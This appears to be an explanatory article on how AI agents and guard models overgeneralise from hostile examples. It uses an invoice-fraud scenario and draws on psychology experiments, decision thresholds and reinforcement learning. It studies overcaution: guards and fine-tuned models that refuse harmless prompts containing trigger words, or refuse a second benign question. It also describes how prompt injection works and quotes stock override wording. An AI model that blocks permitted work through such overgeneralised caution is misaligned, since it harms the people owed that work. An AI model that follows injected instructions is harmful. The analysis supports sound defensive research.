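# How AI agents overgeneralise learned threats to harmless situations that look similar

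## What a learned threat association is

A learned threat association is a link that an agent forms between features of a situation and the harm it expects there. The link helps the agent avoid dangers it has met before, but it also makes the agent mistakenly avoid harmless situations that share those features. Psychologists have studied this error in people and animals for about a century, and AI systems that learn from attacks can make a similar one.

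An AI agent that handles a company's incoming invoices might pay a fraudulent one. The invoice is a PDF from a new supplier, contains the word "urgent", and changes the bank details for the payment. The company loses the money, and the agent is told about the loss and learns from it. The following week, it blocks a genuine PDF invoice from a caterer the company has never used, and then a genuine urgent bill from the electricity firm.

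An agent is a system that takes in information about its situation and acts on it, for example by paying or blocking an invoice. Most agents in the current literature are built around a large language model (LLM). Deployment is the release of an agent into real use. Generalisation means applying what one learned in one situation to others that resemble it. Every agent needs to do this, since no two invoices are identical. Overgeneralisation means applying a learned response to situations where it is not warranted. The accounts agent raises a false alarm when it blocks the caterer, because it treats a safe situation as dangerous, whereas its earlier payment to the fraudster was a miss, because it treated a dangerous situation as safe. The two errors have different consequences, and reducing one tends to increase the other.

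A false alarm does not by itself prove overgeneralisation. Suppose a long-standing supplier really does switch banks, and the agent holds the payment until someone has phoned to check. The invoice was genuine, so the hold was a false alarm, but the phone call was a reasonable precaution because changed bank details were how the money was misdirected the first time. The PDF format and the word "urgent" are surface features, visible properties that accompanied the harm without causing it. An agent that blocks invoices because they are PDFs has learned the wrong lesson, even if an invoice it blocks turns out to be fraudulent.

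Few studies follow a single agent from a hostile encounter to the false alarms afterwards. The evidence comes from separate studies of filters that screen for attacks, language agents with memory, and reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards and penalties. The most direct experiments on how a threat association spreads were done with people.

### Where an agent stores the lesson

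*Next-Generation Agentic Reinforcement Learning Systems Enable Self-Evolving Agents* (Yan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed language agent as a composite of a base model, a harness (the prompts and software around the model), memory, tools and guardrails. The lesson of the fraudulent invoice could be stored in the model's weights, in a guard model or in the agent's memory, and how broadly the agent applies it depends a good deal on where it is stored.

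Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) traces the knowledge they hold to pre-training on a large body of text and to post-training. If developers add the fraud case to the training data, the lesson becomes part of how the model reads every invoice. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, notes that one set of weights serves millions of users with different histories, and that knowledge in weights is difficult to update selectively. One company's fraud could therefore make the agent more suspicious at companies that never suffered one, and developers would struggle to remove that lesson alone. *Route to Remember* (2026), which trained facts about users into a model, found that the model handled recent material well but lost facts as they aged, and could not tell when a fact had never been recorded. To address this, it checked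 the model's answers against a written store.

A guard model is a separate model that screens the inputs, outputs or actions of another model. In the invoice case, it would allow or block each payment the agent proposes before it reaches the bank. The agent itself may not have learned any threat association. The caterer couldn't tell an overcautious guard from an overcautious agent, since the bill goes unpaid either way, but retraining the agent would not fix the guard. Guards can also change during use. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) covers guardrail tools that do so, and it lists tools, the model, the memory and the workflow among the parts that a self-evolving agent can alter.

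Agent memory consists of notes or records that an agent carries from one session to later ones. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey, lists failures among the things that agents store in order to act better next time. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the process as two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t, \mathcal{R}(M_t, x_t), g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

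At step *t* the agent receives an input *x*, such as an invoice. The function R retrieves whatever seems relevant to that input from the memory *M*. The policy π, usually a language model with weights θ, then picks an action *a* based on the input, the retrieved notes and the agent's goals *g*. Afterwards the function U updates the memory based on the action, what the agent observed (*o*) and any signal of success or failure (*r*).

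The fraud enters the store through the second equation, perhaps as a note that urgent PDF invoices may be fraudulent. The note then affects payments through the first equation whenever R fetches it for a later invoice. The weights θ do not change. An engineer can open the store and read or delete the note, so the store is the easiest place to inspect, though a note can be far broader than the original episode justifies.

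A lesson can move from where the agent first stored it. *ENGRAM* (2026) sorts existing methods by whether experience changes the acting model's weights or an external memory, and its own method moves experience from memory into weights. Before removing anything from memory, the method compares the updated model without the stored episodes to the original model with them. An agent could therefore keep raising a false alarm after the note that first caused it has been removed.

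### Learning before release and learning after it

Yan and colleagues report that in large enterprise services, operators freeze an agent's weights, system prompts, tools and harness at deployment. To improve the agent, people have to inspect records of what it did, collect data, retrain the model or rewrite its prompts, and release it again. A frozen accounts agent would keep paying the same kind of fraudulent request until its developers released a new version. If that version blocked too many legitimate payments, the cause would be the examples or instructions the developers chose.

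The paper contrasts this with a self-evolving agent, a deployed agent whose behaviour can improve through its own experience. Its example is OpenClaw, a personal assistant that works across a single user's inbox, calendar and messages. The paper argues for building systems that learn continually, which is a reason to stress how static present agents are. *Route to Remember* treats keeping a user's memory in text as ordinary for today's agents. The two accounts are compatible because the list of parts that operators freeze does not include memory, so an agent can accumulate notes about a user or a supplier even if its weights never change.

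Yan and colleagues propose choosing how to update an agent based on how it failed. If the agent repeatedly lacks a fact, it needs a new memory entry, while a broad failure that persists across customers and tasks may justify updating its weights. Under this rule, a single fraudulent invoice at one company would justify a memory entry at most. The rule is still a proposal, because their prototype implements only weight updates.

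Before release, developers choose the examples the agent learns from. They can include the fraudulent invoice among thousands of harmless ones and test the result before any customer uses it. After release, the agent learns from whatever arrives, in the order it arrives, and some of it comes from people who are trying to cheat. A deployed agent may also have learned both a general wariness from training and a specific one from last week's fraud, and developers can't tell from a blocked invoice alone which of them caused the block.

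### Fear conditioning and the generalisation gradient

Psychologists produce threat associations in the laboratory through a procedure they usually call fear conditioning. They present a tone or shape that means nothing to the subject shortly before an electric shock. After some repetitions, the signal alone triggers a defensive response, such as freezing in rats or sweaty palms in people. The researchers then present similar tones or shapes without a shock. *Generalization of fear-potentiated startle in the presence of auditory cues* describes the typical result, a generalisation gradient, in which the response is strongest to the original signal and weakens as the new signals resemble it less.

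In *The impact of inherently aversive contexts on visuocortical processing of generalized threat*, Stegmann and Gamer (2025) showed 52 people striped patches at eight different tilts and gave a shock with only one of them. The threat response spread to neighbouring tilts, both in participants' ratings and in how much their pupils widened. Earlier studies they cite found similar effects for faces, object categories and whole settings, so the resemblance need not be a simple physical one. The usual "better safe than sorry" explanation is that, over the course of evolution, generalising threats improved the odds of survival enough to outweigh some false alarms.

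In *Anxiety sensitivity and intolerance of uncertainty track distinct neurobehavioral dimensions of avoidance*, Berg, Emich and colleagues (2026) tested 135 adults, 58 of whom had an anxiety-related disorder, in a game where being careful reduced the chance of a reward. Participants steered a farmer to his crops by a short road or a long one. The short road gave a better chance of a harvest, and it brought a shock only when a ring of one particular size was on the screen. As the rings looked less like the dangerous one, people expected less risk and took the long road less often. The spread of expected risk and the spread of avoidance correlated moderately across participants (0.42), so some people evidently expected harm from a safe ring but still took the short road.

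The same process can go much further outside the laboratory. *Measuring maladaptive avoidance* (Ball and Gunaydin, 2022) describes a car-crash survivor who avoids the intersection where the crash happened and then gives up driving altogether.

### An experiment on avoiding look-alikes

*Value generalization in human avoidance learning* (Norbury, Robbins and Seymour, 2018) reports the human experiment closest to the accounts agent, because participants could act to prevent the harm but were penalised for doing so. They saw flower-like shapes that differed only in how spiky they were. Two of the shapes were dangerous, and a participant who did nothing when one appeared received a painful shock on 80% of trials. One shape was safe. Pressing an escape button always prevented the shock, but every five presses added one extra shock at the end of the block. The best strategy was to press only for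 the dangerous shapes.

The task also included four look-alikes, one slightly spikier and one slightly less spiky than each dangerous shape. These never led to a shock. The researchers tested how well each of the 26 people in the brain scanner group could tell the shapes apart the day before the task, then set the look-alikes so that the person could distinguish them from the dangerous shape 75% of the time. Each of the five blocks had 38 trials, and each look-alike appeared only twice per block, so people had little chance to learn that it was harmless. Another 482 people did the same task online, with a loss of 10 cents instead of a shock.

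Both groups avoided the look-alikes more than the safe shape but less than the dangerous ones. Norbury and colleagues report the look-alike rates below, and the rates in the other two rows can be calculated from the differences they give.

| Shape | Share of trials avoided, scanner group (26) | Share of trials avoided, online group (482) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | about 82% | about 83% |
| Look-alike, never punished | 22% | 63% |
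| Safe | about 4% | about 28% |

The gap between 22% and 63% does not establish that losing money spreads caution further than pain does. The online look-alikes were based on the average eyesight of a pilot group, and nobody controlled how far people sat from their screens, so the shapes may have been harder to tell apart. Norbury and colleagues also suspect that online participants paid less attention. This is consistent with the bottom row, where people online pressed the button for the plainly safe shape more than a quarter of the time.

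A more basic difficulty is that confusion alone could explain most of the scanner group's avoidance. If a person mistakes a look-alike for its dangerous neighbour on a quarter of trials, we would expect roughly 20% avoidance, and the group showed 22%. Pressing the button when in doubt was also sensible. The dangerous stimulus brought a shock 80% of the time and each press carried a penalty equivalent to a fifth of a shock, so pressing was worthwhile whenever the participant put the chance of danger above one in four. Some of these false alarms were therefore reasonable given what the participant could see.

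To test whether participants were doing more than confusing similar shapes, the researchers fitted three learning models to their choices. Each model updates an estimate of how bad it is to leave a given shape alone. In the simplest model, shapes affect each other's estimates only when participants mistake one for another. In the second, an outcome for one shape also shifts the estimates for similar shapes, by an amount that falls along a bell curve as similarity decreases. The third uses separate bell curves for harmful and harmless outcomes. It fitted best in both groups, though less decisively in the scanner group (a probability of 0.82 that it was the most common pattern among participants, against nearly 1 online). The fitted width for harmful outcomes was 0.75 in the scanner group and 0.70 online, compared with 0.03 and 0.06 for harmless outcomes. A shock therefore changed what participants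 expected from similar shapes, while an uneventful trial taught them almost nothing about shapes other than the one they had just seen. If a learning system has the same imbalance, one fraud will raise its estimate of the risk from many similar suppliers, but an honest invoice will lower that estimate for almost none besides the supplier that sent it.

### What the comparison with animals supports

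People, rats and accounts agents must all decide how widely to apply what they learn from a few harmful episodes, each with many features. This shared problem is enough to justify borrowing the terms and experimental designs used with people and rats, especially tests that use harmless situations resembling the harmful ones.

A learned threat association does not justify saying that an AI agent feels fear. Even in people, the learned response can occur without the feeling. LeDoux (2022), in *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, cites studies in which threatening images, shown too briefly for anyone to notice them, set off bodily responses in people who reported no fear. He wants to keep the word "fear" for the conscious state and to rename the laboratory procedure "threat conditioning". He mentions a colleague's objection that this approach would take psychiatry back to a time when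 subjectivity ruled it. But their dispute is about how to describe animals and patients, who have brains, unlike AI agents. When an agent blocks an invoice, we can conclude that it learned something without assuming that it feels anything.

The comparison also doesn't predict the shape of an AI system's generalisation gradient. Norbury's shapes varied along one line, from smooth to spiky, and the researchers knew the smallest difference each person could see. Invoices vary in format, sender, wording and account number all at once, and two that look alike to a bookkeeper may be far apart in a model's internal representation, or the other way round. Experiments on people cannot establish which of those features the agent's caution will depend on.

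## When caution has spread too far

An accounts agent that blocks a caterer's invoice may have overgeneralised, or it may be accepting a small loss to avoid a large one. We can't tell which without knowing how likely the invoice is to be fraudulent, and how much harm it would do to block a genuine invoice or pay a fraudulent one.

### The threshold for avoidance

Suppose that paying a fraudulent invoice costs the company an amount *L*, and blocking a genuine one costs it *B*. Let *p* be the probability that a particular invoice is fraudulent. If the agent pays, the expected loss is *pL*. If it blocks, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*B*, because blocking does damage only when the invoice is genuine. Blocking is the cheaper choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to

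$$p > \frac{B}{B+L}$$

If missing a fraudulent invoice costs a company 100 and blocking a genuine one costs 1, an agent should block any invoice whose risk of fraud is above 1/101, or just under 1%. If it blocks a large batch of invoices that each have a 2% risk, it will stop about 49 genuine ones for every fraudulent one. Blocking is still the right policy, even though 98% of the blocks are false alarms, because the company saves 100 for every 49 it loses.

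The threshold rises quickly as false alarms become more expensive. The table keeps the cost of a miss at 100.

| Cost of a false alarm | Block when the probability of fraud exceeds | Most genuine invoices worth blocking to stop one fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1% | 100 |
| 10 | about 9% | 10 |
| 50 | about 33% | 2 |
| 100 | 50% | 1 |

The bill from a caterer who waits two days for payment might belong in the top row, and the bill from an electricity firm that cuts off the power might belong near the bottom. An agent that uses the same threshold for both will get at least one wrong.

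### Nesse's argument for cheap false alarms

*The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018), a paper on evolution and medicine, uses a similar calculation to explain why anxiety, pain and vomiting so often occur when nothing is wrong. In its example, an animal hears a noise that a lion could have made. Running away uses 100 calories, and an attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000. If running gives complete protection, the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 100/10,000, or 1%.

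His formula divides the calories used in responding by the calories lost to the danger. It differs slightly from *B*/(*B* + *L*) because the animal uses the 100 calories even when the lion is real. The two formulas agree exactly if *L* is the calories running saves minus the calories it uses, here 9,900. The one-in-four threshold in Norbury's flower task comes from the same rule.

In Nesse's example, at most 99% of a well-adjusted animal's responses should be false alarms over the long run, and the actual rate should usually be lower. Nesse concludes that the rate will be 99%, but that is true only if every noise the animal runs from carries exactly a 1% risk. Some noises will be much more suspicious, and a larger share of those will come from real lions.

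Engineers reason the same way about real smoke alarms. Johnson (2013) points out that they deliberately make alarms sensitive enough to go off for burnt toast, because toast and fires can put similar particles in the air and missing a fire is much worse than a false alarm. Nesse limits his principle to cases where responding does little harm, missing a danger does great harm, and the danger is uncertain. An agent that blocks payments may not meet the first condition, particularly if its designers count the company's losses but not the supplier's.

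Automatic systems produced 42.7% of Poland's false fire alarms in 2021 but only 1.3% of its real ones, according to figures in *Identifying Characteristic Fire Properties with Stationary and Non-Stationary Fire Alarm Systems*. These are shares of different totals, so they don't show what proportion of the automatic alarms were false. To judge whether the systems are oversensitive, we would also need to know how much a wasted call-out costs and how much damage the real alarms prevented.

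Frequent false alarms do not by themselves change the threshold for blocking. If it is worth blocking one invoice with a 2% risk, it is worth blocking a thousand, provided that each false alarm does the same harm, which is often not the case. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* starts with a model in which fleeing always has the same payoffs, then considers animals whose energy reserves are running down. A supplier may likewise forgive one late payment but stop delivering after the fifth. Each false alarm then does more harm than the last, so the agent should require stronger evidence before it blocks another of that supplier's invoices.

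### Wrong probabilities and wrong thresholds

By this rule, an agent overgeneralises when it overestimates the probability of harm or takes precautions when that probability is too low to justify them. Suppose the caterer's invoice has a 0.2% chance of being fraudulent and the right threshold for blocking it is about 1%. One agent has learned to distrust PDFs from new suppliers, so it puts the chance at 5% and blocks the payment. Another agent estimates 0.2% correctly but blocks anything above 0.1%. Retraining on better examples would help only the first agent, because the second needs a higher threshold.

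An agent with poor information can also raise many false alarms without making either mistake. Signal detection theory separates a detector's sensitivity (how well it tells danger from safety) from its criterion (how readily it raises an alarm). *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* used two alarm systems in a quality control experiment where half the products were faulty. Both systems had the same neutral criterion, meaning that neither leaned towards caution. With the more sensitive system, 10% of alarms were false, compared with 30% for the less sensitive one. The extra false alarms came entirely from the second system's weaker ability to tell good products from bad.

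We can't tell from the number of false alarms whether an agent is too cautious unless we also know how much false alarms and misses cost. If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, and over a long period the agent blocks 500 genuine invoices for every fraudulent one, its blocking has cost more than it saved. But we still can't tell from these totals whether its estimates of the risk of fraud were too high or its threshold for blocking was too low.

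Psychologists have more trouble applying such a standard to people. Raymond, Steele and Seriès (2017) note in *Modeling Trait Anxiety* that no objective rules determine when anxiety is appropriate, because that depends on what a person has learned about danger over a lifetime. A company can at least write down what a fraud and a late payment cost, and compare its agent's estimates with what happened. For a fair comparison, someone has to find out whether the blocked invoices were genuine.

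### Shepard's law and the reach of a single example

To estimate the risk of a new invoice, an agent has to decide how much a past fraud reveals about it. The psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a general answer for living things. In *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science* (1987), he arranged stimuli in a "psychological space", where distance reflects how readily a response to one stimulus carries over to another. The probability of generalising falls approximately exponentially with that distance:

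$$g(d) \approx e^{-kd}$$

Here *d* is the distance between the old stimulus and the new one, and *k* sets how quickly the response fades. Marjieh (2024) describes the law as intended for intelligent entities anywhere in the universe. Applying it to an AI agent would first require measuring the distance between stimuli as the agent represents them.

*Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* (Shepard and Kannappan, 1990) restates the argument from which Shepard derived the curve. An animal that eats a poisonous plant can infer that other plants of that kind are poisonous too. The kind occupies some region of psychological space, which Shepard calls the consequential region. The animal knows that this region contains the plant it ate, but it doesn't know the region's size, shape or exact location. A plant that closely resembles the poisonous one would fall inside most of the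 regions that fit the evidence, while a very different plant would fall inside only the largest. Averaging over these regions produces a curve close to an exponential for almost any reasonable assumption about their sizes.

The law describes how belief should spread, but an agent also needs a threshold for acting on that belief. Suppose an agent puts the risk at 80% for an exact copy of the original fraud, with the risk falling exponentially as invoices become less similar. If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the agent should block invoices out to a distance of about 4.4/*k*. If the two errors do equal harm, it should block them only out to about 0.47/*k*. The first distance is more than nine times the second, though the agent's beliefs are the same, so wide avoidance alone doesn't show that an agent has exaggerated the danger.

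### What further examples should change

The Bayesian version of Shepard's theory drops the requirement that similar things lie near each other in a space. The learner considers any sets of situations that might share the harmful consequence, such as "invoices that change the bank details" or "all PDFs". It then adds up the probabilities of the sets that contain the new case:

$$P(y \in C \mid X) = \sum_{h \ni y} P(h \mid X)$$

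*C* is the true set of harmful cases, *X* is the examples seen so far, *y* is the new case, and each *h* is a candidate for *C*. An invoice that belongs to few plausible candidate sets has a low probability of being harmful, even if it looks almost identical to the original fraud.

An invented calculation shows how the result depends on the number of examples. The agent starts with three equally likely explanations for the frauds it has seen. Every fraud so far has been a PDF from a new supplier that changed the bank details, so all three explanations fit. For simplicity, assume that every invoice covered by the correct explanation is fraudulent and that the agent's examples are a random sample of those invoices. Any particular example is then more probable under a narrow explanation than under a broad one, because the narrow one covers fewer invoices.

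| Explanation | Share of all invoices covered | Probability after one fraud | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices that change bank details | 2% | 82% | 96% | 99.2% |
| Invoices from new suppliers | 10% | 16% | 3.8% | 0.8% |
| PDF invoices | 80% | 2% | 0.1% | below 0.01% |

The caterer is a new supplier that sends PDFs and has not changed its bank details, so its risk is the sum of the lower two rows. That sum is about 18% after one fraud, 4% after two and 0.8% after three. With a threshold just under 1%, the agent should block the caterer after one or two frauds and pay it after three. The risk falls with each fraud because, if any PDF could be fraudulent, it would be very unlikely for all three frauds to involve changed bank details.

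After more attacks of the same kind, a rational agent should therefore be cautious about fewer cases, although it may be more certain about those that remain. This narrowing depends on assuming that the examples are a random sample of harmful cases. If examples are encountered independently of which set is harmful, the caterer's risk stays at two-thirds no matter how many matching frauds the agent sees.

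Harmless examples more directly narrow the set of situations an agent treats as threats. Shepard and Kannappan simulated their effect in a small neural network, using 20 stimuli arranged along a line. After the network learned that stimulus 10 had a consequence, its response faded exponentially on both sides. They added stimulus 12 as a second positive example, then presented stimulus 9 without the consequence. The response then fell sharply between 10 and 9. A single harmless example next to the threat had limited the spread in that direction, which is why such near misses are so useful for correcting an agent.

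### Agents that forgot about danger

Some earlier work on reinforcement learning agents dealt with the opposite error. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first appeared in 2016) studied agents that learned to avoid a catastrophe but later repeated it. The agents used deep Q-networks (DQNs), neural networks that estimate how much reward will follow from each available action.

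A DQN trains on a store of its own recent experiences. Once it learns to avoid a cliff, it stops collecting experiences of falling off, and the old ones eventually drop out of the store. Further training then changes the network's estimates with no examples of falling to correct them. A larger penalty for falling doesn't help once the store no longer contains any falls. Keeping every experience only delays the problem, because the falls become a tiny fraction of the training data.

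To demonstrate this, the researchers built a game called Adventure Seeker, in which a player walks left or right along a hill that slopes upward to the right. The player earns more reward higher up, but going past either edge ends the game. The DQN quickly learned to stay on the hill. With more training, it began moving right wherever it was, and fell off again.

Lipton and colleagues added a separate network, the fear model, which estimates the chance that a state will lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the states within that radius go into a permanent danger store, and earlier states from the same episode go into a safe store. The fear model trains on equal numbers from each. The agent then learns from a modified target:

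$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - \lambda F(s')$$

Training moves the estimate towards the target *y*. This target combines the immediate reward *r* with the best value *Q* available from the next state *s′*, then subtracts the fear model's output *F* multiplied by a fear factor λ. The agent therefore assigns lower values to states that tend to precede a catastrophe, even after it has stopped visiting them.

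In Adventure Seeker, all the agents with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. The fear model raised the score on all three Atari games tested and reduced deaths in Asteroids, but in Seaquest the agents died about as often as before. Replaying catastrophes more often during training did not improve on the ordinary DQN.

Widening the fear radius, the number of steps before a failure that are labelled dangerous, spreads caution further and could cause false alarms. In Cart-Pole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a short radius gave unreliable results. On the bad runs, the fear model flagged danger only in the last five moves, when the agent could no longer recover. The researchers widened the radius to 20 steps. This also labels more recoverable states as dangerous, including the starting position if an episode ends in fewer than 20 steps.

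Training the fear model on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states stops it from forgetting rare dangers, but also inflates its risk estimates wherever danger is uncommon. It would give a state that looks equally like both groups a risk of about 50%, although the true chance of catastrophe might be 1%.

Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward an agent can lose through this caution. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters the danger zone at most a fraction ε of the time, the average loss is at most λε, where λ is the fear factor. With the fear factor of 0.5 that they used for Atari and an ε of 2%, the loss is at most 0.01. With the factor of 40 from Adventure Seeker and the same ε, the loss could reach 0.8, most of the possible range. The guarantee is useful only if good behaviour rarely takes the agent near danger, and that condition fails if the fear model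 marks ordinary, productive states as dangerous.

### Recognising known dangers in new places

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) asked whether agents would avoid a familiar danger in an unfamiliar place, in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*. A summary by OATML, the Oxford group behind the work, gives the example of a hot oven, which is dangerous to touch even in a room one has never entered.

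In one experiment, deep Q-networks (DQNs) were trained on small grids, each with one square of lava and one goal, then tested on new layouts without further learning. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, stepping in lava lost 1, and running out of time scored 0. After training on 1,000 grids, the standard DQN still walked into lava on some of the new ones. Averaging the estimates of nine separately trained networks reduced how often this happened, as did adding a blocker, a classifier that predicts whether an action will be catastrophic. If the blocker rejects an action, the agent tries its next choice. If it rejects them all, the episode ends.

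The blocker reduced misses, but when trained on more than 100 grids, the agent with a blocker solved fewer new grids than the ordinary DQN. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the blocker may have been "over-cautious", stopping some episodes that would have succeeded. OATML's summary is more favourable than the paper, reporting that the modifications did not reduce the share of grids solved.

The threshold formula helps locate the likely fault. In the researchers' examples, the blocker rejects an action when it predicts a risk above 50%. That is the break-even point under the game's scoring if a block ends an episode that would otherwise have reached the goal, because a false alarm and a miss then each lose 1 point. The researchers regard lava as much worse than running out of time, which would justify a threshold below 50%. If the blocker was too cautious at 50%, it probably overestimated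 the risk on unfamiliar grids. Raising the threshold would have let more episodes finish, but it would also have allowed some steps into lava.

Kenton and colleagues also ran tests in CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent may jump and land in lava several steps later, unable to change course in the air. Combining five agents did not significantly reduce catastrophes, so they used the agents' value estimates, and how much those estimates disagreed, to decide when to call for human help. An agent that calls more readily catches more fatal jumps but also interrupts the person for more safe ones. Including disagreement made the predictions more accurate, so the agent could catch more fatal jumps with the same number of interruptions. The improvement was clearest when the agents had trained on only 10 levels and had to predict a catastrophe one step ahead. It shrank when they had trained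 on more levels or had to predict further ahead.

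## How a few hostile examples teach the wrong warning signs

The fraudulent invoice had four features: it was a PDF, it came from a new supplier, it contained the word "urgent" and it changed the bank details. Suppose the accounts agent learns a rule that lists some of these features and flags an invoice as fraudulent if it has every listed feature. Each feature can be on or off the list, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible rules, and all of them fit the one fraud equally well. The narrowest rule lists all four features, while the broadest lists none and so flags every invoice.

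The next invoice is a PDF from a caterer, a new supplier, with no urgency or new bank details. Four of the rules would block it: "PDF", "new supplier", "PDF from a new supplier" and the empty rule, which blocks every invoice. The other 12 would allow it. The fraud fits all 16 rules equally well, so whether the agent pays the caterer depends on which rules it already preferred.

More examples of fraud may not help. A second fraud with the same four features eliminates no rules. If the second fraud arrives as a web link instead of a PDF, it eliminates the eight rules that require a PDF, including the narrowest one. No fraud can eliminate the empty rule, because that rule flags every invoice. Only harmless invoices can eliminate it, and the ones that share most of the fraud's features eliminate the most rules.

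In the earlier calculation, further frauds cleared the caterer only because the agent treated them as a random sample. An agent that only checks which rules fit does not do this. The problem also grows quickly with the number of features. An invoice with 20 features allows more than a million rules of this kind, and a paragraph of text has far more than 20 features.

### Why training settles on easy cues

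The best evidence on this comes from defences against prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in a message or document so that a language model will follow them instead of its user's. Some developers add a guard model to screen what the language model reads, while others train the language model further (fine-tune it) on examples of attacks and harmless prompts. These systems learn from thousands of attacks, but if most of the attacks follow the same few patterns, the extra examples do little to help the system distinguish the real signs of an attack from features that happen to appear alongside them.

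*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains why such training goes wrong. Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error on prompts labelled "harmless" or "attack", but the label doesn't record what made a prompt an attack. Many attacks in the training data come late in the prompt and repeat stock phrases about disregarding earlier instructions, so a model can predict the label from position or wording alone.

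In an invented training set of 500 attacks and 500 harmless prompts, the word "ignore" appears in 480 attacks and 5 harmless prompts. A model that rejects every prompt with that word gets 975 of the 1,000 right. Working out what each sender wanted could correct only the other 25, so little error remains to push the model towards a better rule. A phrase that appears in only 10 attacks would reduce the error much less, so training favours cues that are common in attacks as well as easy to detect.

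Li and colleagues express the condition as an inequality:

$$I(\phi(x); z) \gg I(\text{intent}(x); z)$$

Here φ(*x*) is a surface feature of the prompt *x*, *z* is its label, and *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the labels are correct, the sender's intent determines the label, so no surface feature can reveal more about it and the inequality can't literally hold. The argument makes better sense as a claim about what is easy to learn, because a model can detect a single word almost immediately but must infer intent from the whole prompt.

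### Harmless sentences with trigger words

In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) named the resulting error over-defence. A guard model makes this error when it flags a harmless sentence for containing words that are common in attacks. In one of their examples, a guard flags a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning in some code.

The NotInject test set measures over-defence with harmless sentences that contain trigger words, which rank much higher by frequency in attacks than in ordinary requests. A language model and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words from the list, leaving 113. The language model then wrote 339 sentences, a third with one trigger word, a third with two and a third with three, and people checked the results.

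Three freely available guards (Fmops, Deepset and Meta's PromptGuard) flagged more than 94% of these sentences, and a fourth, ProtectAIv2, flagged 43%. The first three also flagged between 65% and 73% of ordinary harmless prompts, so trigger words were not their only problem. LlamaGuard3 flagged only one of the 339 sentences but missed 72% of the attacks in a separate test, so a low flagging rate doesn't necessarily mean a guard works well.

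Li and Liu also trained their own guard, and their results show how a small number of attacks can make a guard flag more harmless text. They added 435 examples to the training data, mostly to cover attacks in neglected formats such as emails and spreadsheets. The guard then caught 76% of attacks instead of 70%, but its false alarm rate on NotInject rose from 25% to 36%. Some of that rise could be chance, because retraining the same kind of model from a different random starting point can shift its false alarm rate by several percentage points. Adding 1,000 harmless sentences containing the words that had triggered false alarms lowered the rate to 13%.

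A shortage of suitable harmless examples can produce the same error in a much simpler detector. In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) trained a detector that weighs words and pairs of words. They used two collections of attacks, one with 175,000 attacks and only 1,200 harmless texts. The detector flagged 65% of the harmless NotInject sentences they tested. After they added sentences of that type to its training data, it flagged under 1%.

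Those results don't show that the trigger words cause the false alarms, since a sentence may look suspicious for other reasons. Li and colleagues tested this more directly by deleting the trigger words from the 113 NotInject sentences that had three of them, then running five guards on the sentences again. The table gives each guard's false refusal rate, the share of harmless inputs it blocked.

| Guard model | Ordinary harmless prompts | Sentences with three trigger words | Same sentences, words deleted |
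|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The paper's main claim is that a single trigger word raises false refusals by up to 50%. That figure comes from comparing the first two columns, but these contain different prompts, and each sentence in the second column has three trigger words. Comparing the last two columns is fairer and shows an effect of 0.9 to 30.1 percentage points. The trigger words account for more than half of the false alarms from ProtectAIv2 and PromptGuard2. LakeraGuard still blocked nearly half of the sentences without these words, so something else must have caused most of its false alarms.

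LakeraGuard's results also conflict with the earlier ones. Li and Liu found that it flagged 42 of 339 sentences. Even if all 42 had contained three trigger words, it would have flagged only 37% of the sentences with three, well below 58.5%. LakeraGuard is a commercial service, so the company may have changed it between the two tests, or the researchers may have used different settings.

Some newer guards do much better. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Granite flagged 1.8% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.5%, and LLaDA-Guard, which the paper introduces, flagged none. These increases suggest that trigger words still influence Granite and Qwen3Guard somewhat, although the highest rate represents 12 of 113 sentences.

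People can also build the same mistake into a filter by hand. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a detector that looks for verbs similar to "reveal" alongside nouns similar to "instructions". A harmless request for the instructions to a chemistry demonstration sets it off. Adding the detector to an existing filter raised false alarms on NotInject from 3 to 13.

### Suspicion of whatever comes later

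Li and colleagues also studied language models fine-tuned to resist attacks. They used two small open models, Llama 3 and Mistral, and two defences. StruQ trains a model to follow instructions in one marked part of the prompt and ignore any in the part that holds data. SecAlign trains a model on pairs of responses to prefer the one that resists the attack.

To test for position bias, the researchers put two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt and asked the models to answer both. The table shows how often the models gave no usable answer to questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects.

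| Model | No answer to the first question | No answer to the second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, undefended | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, undefended | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

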